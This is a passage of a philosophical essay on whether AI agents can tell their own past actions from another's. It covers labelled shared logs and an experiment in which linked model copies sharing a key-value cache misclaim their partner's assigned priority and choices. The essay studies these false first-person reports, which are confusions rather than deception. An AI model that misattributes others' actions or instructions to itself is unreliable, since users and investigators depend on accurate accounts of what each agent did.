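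Suppose the company starts a second copy of agent 7 and gives it the same instructions. The first copy runs the test. The second copy reads "Agent 7 ran the test", sees in its instructions that it is agent 7, and concludes that it ran the test.

An agent with this label ran the test, and the second copy has this label. But it doesn't follow that the second copy ran the test, just as a guard who learns that a guard opened the gate can't conclude that he opened it himself. The reasoning works only if "agent 7" refers to exactly one agent. If it refers to the first copy, the second copy is wrong to think "I am agent 7". If it refers to the job that both copies do, "I ran the test" is true only when "I" also refers to the job. A cryptographic signature on the entry wouldn't distinguish the copies if they shared a key.

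Giving each copy its own label solves the problem when the copies start separately, but it is less clear what to do if the software duplicates a running session. Both sessions would then have the command that ran the test in their contexts, like the two people who both quasi-remember Jones's actions after he divides. The software could label them 7a and 7b and record that both came from agent 7, so that neither would mistake the other's later work for its own. But the test took place before there were two sessions, so no label can settle whether 7a should say "I ran it" or "the session I came from ran it".

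### Is reliability enough?

Someone could reply that self-knowledge needs reliability, not immunity. The woman who reads in her diary that she took the cat to the vet knows that she took it, even though her claim depends on the diary being hers. Suppose the software labels 99 per cent of entries and 99.5 per cent of sessions correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, both premises in agent 7's reasoning will rest on correct labels about 98.5 per cent of the time.

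An agent whose private store describes only its own actions has de facto immunity to misidentification, but it might still be wrong more often than an agent using a labelled shared store. If one in ten of its notes records as completed a command that the database refused, one in ten of the claims it bases on those notes will be false. A user who needs to know what happened would be better off with the labelled store.

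Agent 7's reasoning is also easier to check. An investigator can compare the label on the entry with the software's log, and the agent's own label with its instructions. If a claim is wrong, the investigator can find out which premise was false.

Errors about an agent's own label tend to fall in the same session, so an average such as 98.5 per cent can mislead. Suppose a developer swaps the labels in the tester's and the coder's instructions by mistake. The tester will claim the coder's past work, deny its own, and be wrong nearly every time, although its reasoning will look the same as in any other session. If this happens in one session in 200, the overall figures will hardly change. The reply therefore works only if the labels are reliable in the current session. The software could check this at the start by comparing the label in the agent's instructions with the one in the software's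 records.

Labels also can't be the source of everything an agent knows about its actions. If the tester signs its own report, it must already know that it ran the test. The software can sign for it, but during the test the tester still needs to know which command it has just issued in order to decide what to do next. It gets that from its current context.

A reliable author label is enough to tell a user who ran the test. It doesn't restore the special access to one's own past that interested Shoemaker, because anyone who can read the entry learns the same thing from it. Once the tester's original context is gone, the planner can know as much about the test as the tester does.

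## Two models joined by a shared internal memory

When the planner copies the tester's finding, it reads a sentence, which software can label with the tester's name. Some developers now let one model read another's key-value cache instead, so it receives the internal states the other model computed rather than text. If the coder could read the tester's cache, it would have access to the states the tester computed while running the import, alongside its own states from the same afternoon.

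In *Mine or Yours?*, Yunlong Xu tests whether a model that shares an internal memory with another model can still tell the other's past from its own. Of the ways AI agents share records, this is the most like Jane's operation, in which surgeons copied the physical traces of Paul's memories into her brain rather than describing Venice to her.

### How the link works

A model reads its cache through many attention heads, each of which compares queries with keys separately. Normally a head reads only the model's own cache. Xu let every head of one model, the receiver, also read the cache of another, the partner:

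head's output = own + *β* × (partner − own), where *β* = *wP* ÷ (*S* + *wP*)

"Own" and "partner" stand for what the head would have read from each cache separately. *S* is the total strength of the query's match with the keys in the receiver's own cache, and *P* is the same total for the partner's cache. Xu sets the weight *w*. If *S* is 3 and *P* is 2, then *β* is 0.4 when *w* is 1, and the output is 60 per cent own and 40 per cent partner. When *w* is 2, the partner's share rises to 57 per cent.

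With *w* = 1, or equal weight, the link has the same effect as joining the two caches, which is what most published systems of this kind do. With *w* = 2, or double weight, the partner's cache counts twice. Attention also depends on how well each cache matches the query, so the two caches can receive unequal attention even at equal weight.

A cache doesn't record authorship, but its keys reflect position. The models in the experiment rotate each key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so a match depends partly on how far back the token was. Anyone who joins two caches therefore has to decide where to put the second one. Some systems, such as ParaThinker, lay it over the receiver's, so that the fiftieth tokens of both caches share a position. Others, such as KVComm and LatentMAS, put it in front, as if the receiver had read it earlier. Xu tried both arrangements with a link made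 for the experiment.

### The private cards

In the paper's example, two copies of one model play Lambda and Theta. Each reads a private card about choosing one of four delivery plans, which differ in cost, speed, reliability and emissions. Lambda's instruction is to choose the fastest plan, and Theta's is to choose the most reliable. Both cards also give the priority of Robin, a colleague who takes no part. Only Lambda's card includes a $6 surcharge for packages sent on a Thursday.

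Each copy first writes a one-sentence note choosing a plan. Xu then freezes Lambda's cache and opens the link, so Theta can read the cache while writing a short reflection on its own choice and answering multiple-choice questions. Theta's card says another participant is working on the same decision, but doesn't mention any link.

Xu's main question to the receiver is, "At the start of this task, which priority were you assigned?" The four possible answers are the three priorities on the cards and one that neither card assigns to anyone. Xu calls it misclaiming when the receiver answers with the partner's priority. Xu asks separately which priority the receiver is using now, because reading a partner's reasons might legitimately change that, while nothing the partner knows can change the original assignment. Xu also asks for the partner's priority and the Thursday surcharge, and asks whether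 someone has inserted another participant's memory into the receiver's own.

The surcharge question tests whether any information gets through the link. As a control, Xu sometimes linked a copy of the receiver's own memory in place of the partner's. The link then worked in the same way but brought in nothing from the partner.

Xu ran 600 episodes on each of two models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (about 8 billion). The names, priorities and amounts varied between episodes. In every episode, both participants were copies of the same model.

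### What the receivers claimed

The table shows how often the receiver named its partner's priority as the one it had received at the start. The figures for text messages come from separate episodes.

| What the receiver could read besides its own card | Weight | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No link | 0% | 0% |
| Partner's cache, laid over its own | Equal | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Partner's cache, in front of its own | Equal | 5.0% | 43.4% |
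| Partner's cache, laid over its own | Double | 95.8% | 85.1% |
| Partner's cache, in front of its own | Double | 36.3% | 72.4% |
| Cache of a partner with a third-person card, laid over its own | Double | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| Signed text message from the partner | No link | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned text message from the partner | No link | 14.6% | 0% |

In the 600 main episodes, the linked receiver gave the partner's surcharge every time, so the partner's information was reaching it. With the caches laid over each other at equal weight, both models misclaimed in about half of their answers. A receiver that ignored whose priority was whose would do the same, because each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner. When the two copies swapped priorities, the same priority usually won again. In Qwen, for example, lowest cost lost in 78 to 90 per cent of answers, whichever copy it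 belonged to.

The results at double weight call for more caution, because some of Llama's mistakes there may come from a general loss of ability. Xu chose this weight because Qwen could still answer general-knowledge questions almost as well as before. Llama's score on those questions fell by 8 to 10 percentage points.

The confusion also affected what a receiver said about its own choices. In the example episode, Qwen's Theta wrote before the link opened that it chose Plan Oak for its reliability. Once linked at double weight, it began its reflection, "I chose Plan Sage because it delivers the fastest", and gave Lambda's code word as its own, even though its own note was still in its context. Plan Sage was the fastest plan, so Lambda's priority favoured it. If Lambda's note did choose Plan Sage, Theta mistook a real decision by Lambda for its own. This is the closest the experiment comes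 to a false "I did this", but Xu doesn't report how often receivers misreported their choices like this.

Naming the owner more clearly did not help. Lambda's ordinary card uses "you", which might lead another reader to think the contents are about itself. Xu therefore rewrote the card to say that "Participant Lambda" had the priority. In a separate set of Qwen episodes at equal weight, the receiver misclaimed in 47.8 per cent of answers with this card and 52.3 per cent with the ordinary one.

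Receivers were no better at keeping the two cards apart when the information was about somebody else. In further episodes, Xu gave Robin one priority on the receiver's card and a different one on the partner's. At equal weight and with overlapping caches, both models gave the partner's version about half the time. So misclaiming seems to be one case of a broader failure to keep the two memories apart.

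The signed text message worked far better. The partner wrote a short reflection on its decision, and Xu added the text after the receiver's card. The receiver never wrongly claimed the priority, and correctly named it as the partner's in 95 per cent of Qwen's answers and 87 per cent of Llama's. Even without a signature, receivers rarely took the partner's priority for their original assignment, although in about two-fifths of answers they said they were now using it. But the message carried less than the cache, so the comparison doesn't show that text alone made the difference.

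### Moving the partner's cache

Xu tested the effect of position more directly by shifting the partner's cache to just in front of the receiver's, leaving its text unchanged. This removed most of the misclaiming in Qwen. In Llama, it made little difference to the main question but changed other answers, as the next table shows. All the figures are for equal weight.

| Receiver's answer | Qwen, laid over | Qwen, in front | Llama, laid over | Llama, in front |
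|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives partner's priority as the one it received | 49.3% | 5.0% | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Gives partner's priority as the one it is using now | 48.4% | 6.5% | 49.5% | 5.8% |
| Correctly gives partner's priority as the partner's | 17.3% | 12.8% | 41.0% | 31.5% |
| Gets both its own and the partner's assignment right | 4.7% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 11.1% |

After the move, Llama's receiver nearly always reported using its own priority, but in more than 40% of its answers it reported having originally received its partner's. A developer who checked only which priority Llama was using would conclude that the confusion was gone.

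The receivers kept attending to the cache. In Qwen at double weight, the partner's share of attention during the main question fell only from 46 to 43 per cent. Shifting the cache by one or two positions had almost no effect, so the cards didn't need to line up word for word. Larger shifts gradually reduced misclaiming in Qwen, but in Llama it fell only when the caches no longer overlapped. Shifting also moves the partner's cache farther from the questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of reduced overlap.

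Qwen seems to use position much more to determine what it was told to do than to determine an ordinary fact. Xu ran episodes in which both cards stated a surcharge, but with different amounts. At equal weight, moving the cache reduced misclaiming from 53.8 to 7.5 per cent, but it reduced the share of answers giving the partner's surcharge only from 50.4 to 42.2 per cent. Llama showed no such difference.

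### Whose priority, and whose memory?

A receiver that had learned to keep the priorities apart should misclaim less often and correctly name the partner's priority more often, but neither model did both. After the move, Qwen's receiver gave Robin's priority as the partner's in 74 per cent of answers, up from 58 per cent. Unlinked receivers also usually guessed Robin's, because their own card did not give the partner's. Moving the cache made the partner's priority less likely to appear in any answer, even when the question was about the partner.

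The receivers could not report the confusion either. At double weight, with overlapping caches, Qwen's receiver said in 96.1 per cent of answers that its memory contained another participant's. It said the same in 93.9 per cent when Xu linked a copy of its own memory, and in 1.1 per cent when there was no link. It could apparently detect that something had been linked, but could hardly tell whether it was foreign. Llama answered yes less often, but was also little better than chance at telling another participant's memory from a copy of its own. An alarm based on these answers would go off almost as often for a harmless copy as for another participant's memory.

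Xu therefore recommends keeping track of each cache's source outside the model. The software that joins two caches can record which agent produced each one when it joins them. But an investigator could learn only where a cache came from by reading this log. The receiver would still mix up the contents unless it could use the log to work out which cache each of its answers came from.

### How people judge where a memory came from

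Psychologists use the term source monitoring for judging where one's memories and ideas came from. The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives the example of telling a joke to the person one heard it from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out the framework that most later research uses. On their account, people work out a memory's source when they recall it, usually quickly and without noticing, rather than reading it from a label stored with the memory.

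People can use several clues to judge where a memory came from. According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, memories of one's own thoughts and plans typically contain more traces of the thinking involved and fewer sights and sounds than memories of outside events. People also consider what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

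In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested how well people remember who came up with which idea. According to an account from SMU, Brown's university, groups of four took turns naming things in categories such as musical instruments and four-legged animals, until each person had named four in each category. Everyone then had to list the items they had named. According to a summary quoted by The Marginalian (2014), 75 per cent of participants listed at least one item that someone else had named. When they had to think of new items, 70 per cent repeated an old one, nearly always somebody else's.

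The 75 per cent figure is a share of people, not of answers. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that people took over others' ideas in 3 to 9 per cent of cases. The two figures are compatible, because a person who gives 16 answers, each with an 8 per cent chance of being someone else's, has about a 74 per cent chance of making at least one such error.

Even this may overstate how often people believed that the ideas were theirs. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy made everyone list as many items as they had originally named. Someone who could remember only three might have added a fourth while suspecting that it was another person's. Xu's receivers also had to choose one of the options and couldn't say that they didn't know.

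Hollins and colleagues let people leave blanks, and had them work in pairs, with each person contributing equally. They asked some participants to recall their own ideas and others to recall their partner's. People credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas as their own. So claiming other people's ideas need not come from a wish for credit. Adults who hear many ideas from many sources will attribute some of them to the wrong person.

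Actions show a similar pattern. In *Observation inflation as source confusion*, Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024) gave 65 people instructions to move pictures of objects into a box on a screen. The participants moved some objects themselves, told an artificial agent called SAM to move others and watched, and only read the instruction for the rest. A day later, they remembered 26 per cent of SAM's actions as their own and 26 per cent of their own as SAM's. They confused their own actions with SAM's more often than with instructions they had only read, which suggests people mix up sources more when the sources are alike.

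Two linked copies of one model are about as alike as sources can be, because they have the same weights and read cards built from the same template. Some models use role labels to recognise their own turns, but the labels don't help here because both copies went through the same sequence of turns. Neither copy thought up its priority, so neither has the traces of thinking that help people recognise an idea as their own. Position is one of the few remaining differences, and Qwen made some use of it.

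The sizes of the errors still differ greatly. If Brown and Murphy's students had recalled everyone's items equally well and ignored who said them, about three-quarters of each student's list would have come from the other three. The actual share was below a tenth. With overlapping caches at equal weight, Xu's receivers did no better than a system that ignored ownership. Source monitoring describes how people usually identify the right source, which these receivers hardly seem to do at all.

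People may resemble the receivers more after working on each other's ideas. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, participants thought of ways to improve ideas from an earlier session, then tried to recall their own ideas a week later. Improving other people's ideas doubled the rate at which participants claimed them as their own, even when they had improved them for someone else to use. A coder that revises a planner's proposal might make the same mistake, but Xu's receivers never worked on their partners' suggestions.

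### Is misclaiming misidentification?

When Theta says it had the priority "fastest delivery", it is right that someone had that priority but wrong about who, so the error is misattribution. By Pryor's test, it is also misidentification if Theta's evidence would still support "someone had this priority" after Theta gave up the belief "I had this priority".

According to McGlynn's *Immunity to wh-misidentification* (2020), Pryor also requires the evidence to come, in the right way, from the other individual, the one the claim is true of. This is usually hard to establish for human memories, but it is easy here because the receiver misclaimed only when it had some access to what the partner knew.

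The evidence also seems to support the weaker claim. After Xu moved the cache, Qwen gave its own priority in 95 per cent of answers and the partner's in 5 per cent. The receiver's share had risen by as much as the partner's had fallen, so before the move Qwen must have given its own priority in about 51 per cent of answers and the partner's in 49 per cent, and practically never the priority that nobody had. Someone using those earlier answers to learn which priorities the cards contained would have been right every time, but only half the time if they were trying to learn which priority was the receiver's.

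But this shows only what an outsider could learn from the answers, not what the receiver itself would conclude. Xu never asked whether *anyone* had a given priority. When Qwen's receiver stopped claiming the partner's priority, it also became less likely to attribute that priority to the partner, so it may not have kept even the weaker claim that someone had it. A researcher could test this by telling a receiver that some of its memory came from elsewhere and then asking, "Did any participant have the priority 'fastest delivery'?"

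If misclaiming is misidentification, it seems to happen without an explicit step such as "Lambda's priority was fastest delivery, and I am Lambda". McGlynn reports Joel Smith's argument that any judgment with separable evidence for "someone" and "me" must rest on an identification of this kind. In Qwen, the receiver misclaimed the partner's priority in 49 per cent of answers but attributed it to the partner in only 17 per cent, so most of its misclaims can't depend on first assigning the priority to Lambda.

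A better comparison is Crispin Wright's example, also in McGlynn's paper, of someone lost in a desert who finds footprints, takes them for their own and concludes that they are walking in circles. The walker can tell that somebody passed by, but is not thinking of a particular person and mistaking that person for themselves. Theta is usually in a similar position, because although Lambda's name is in the cache, Theta seldom connects it with the priority.

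The receiver also does not seem to find its own assignment by looking up its name. Xu asked for the priority in "participant Theta's original private record", using the receiver's own name. After the move, Qwen answered correctly in only 54 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent when the question said "you". If Qwen answered the "you" question by working out Theta's priority and then recognising that it was Theta, it could hardly do better on that question than on the one about Theta. Shoemaker noticed that people also do without this step of identifying themselves, but its absence did not protect Qwen from the error.

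### Content without an owner

Evans would probably say that the link gives Theta an illusion about its own past, because on his view an apparent memory always presents what happened as having happened to oneself. The ordinary cards fit this account, since the partner's card contains the word "you" and Theta might read it as addressed to itself.

The third-person card is harder to fit. Nothing in that card presents the priority as the receiver's, yet the receiver's answers do so just as often. Pryor suggests that human memory tells us both that somebody did something and that it was us, which McGlynn calls a "package deal". In the linked receiver, the "I" seems to come from the question, which asks what "you" were assigned, while the cache supplies the priority.

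The timing results support the same conclusion. In one set of Qwen episodes at double weight, the receiver misclaimed in 97.1 per cent of answers when the link stayed open, but in only 1.3 per cent when Xu closed it after the reflection and before the questions. In the main episodes, opening the link only for the questions still produced misclaims in 72.7 per cent of answers. The receiver seems to attribute the priority to itself or its partner while answering, and the partner's cache has to be available at that moment.

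The receiver loses nearly all of the effect when the connection closes, whereas a person who takes over someone else's memory keeps it. This could be a reason to deny that the receiver remembers anything. But Martin and Deutscher's imaginary creatures also remember nothing when separated from their metal boxes, and they count as remembering while connected. The linked receiver is like a creature wearing two boxes, its own and its neighbour's. The cache also preserves the states the partner computed, which a one-line note does not.

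A defender of Evans has a stronger reply, which is that the receiver mixes up the two cards' statements about Robin and the surcharge as readily as their statements about itself. This shows a failure to keep two sources apart, whereas Evans's claim was about how memory presents oneself. Each copy also read its priorities on a card, which is unlike remembering from the inside how one climbed a wall, with a point of view and a sense of effort. Even if the linked states contain no owner, it doesn't follow that a memory of climbing could lack one.

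R.B. is a better test for Evans, because his memories were human and accurate. *The experience of ownership in memory* (Fernández, The Brains Blog, 2019) calls him the one relatively clear case of someone disowning memories, and uses the case to argue that the feeling that a memory is one's own is real. R.B. lacked this feeling but still made the right claim, whereas the receiver claims something that belongs to another model. If Klein and Nichols are right that separate parts of the human memory system supply the scene and the sense of owning it, perhaps the receiver has something like the first part and no reliable substitute for the second. Its states would then differ from ordinary human memory but could still be useful as records of the past.

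So the experiment gives little reason to reject Evans's account of people, but it does count against assuming that any system that can use information about the past must also register whose past it was. William Hirstein made a similar assumption in 2008 when he proposed connecting two people's brains and expected the receiving person to recognise the other's thoughts as not their own. Nobody can yet check this in people, because existing connections between human brains pass only simple signals. If a linked person behaved like Xu's receivers, they would report the other person's thoughts as their own, without mentioning anyone else.

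Jane had an advantage over the receivers because she knew about her operation and could ask Paul about the lightning. Xu mentioned inserted memories to the receivers only when asking whether there was one. Nobody knows whether a receiver would misclaim less if its card explained the link at the start.

### How far the result extends

Both models are small, and they differed so much when Xu moved the cache that it is hard to predict how a larger one would behave. All the episodes came from one family of invented tasks. Xu tested two rewritten versions of the task, one with the cards set out as tables and one with laptops to deliver, but only on Qwen. Moving the cache reduced misclaiming in both versions.

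Real systems also differ from Xu's link. KVComm, for example, shares the cache from only some of the model's layers. ParaThinker's developers found that a model reading several streams of reasoning at the same positions could not distinguish which stream a token came from, so they trained it with an added signal for each stream. Their finding is independent evidence of the problem, and the added signal is a possible remedy, but Xu did not test whether such signals would prevent misclaiming. Other developers have reported that reusing or combining internal states can make agents mix up their tasks or decisions. They treated this as a loss of accuracy and did not study which agent's task a model treated as its own.

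Nobody seems to have published a replication or a version with larger models yet. Another useful test would place the partner's cache *after* the receiver's card, where the signed message went. If receivers then stopped misclaiming, reading order would matter more than whether they read text or a cache.

The experiment counted answers about assignments, not actions, which is its largest gap as evidence about claims of the form "I did this." Theta's switch from Plan Oak to Plan Sage suggests that answers about actions could also be wrong, but it is a single example at double weight. A direct test could have one copy of a model drop a staging table while the other restores a backup, then link their caches and ask each what it did. The database's log would show which answers were true. A copy that claimed the other's action would be making the mistake Shoemaker described.
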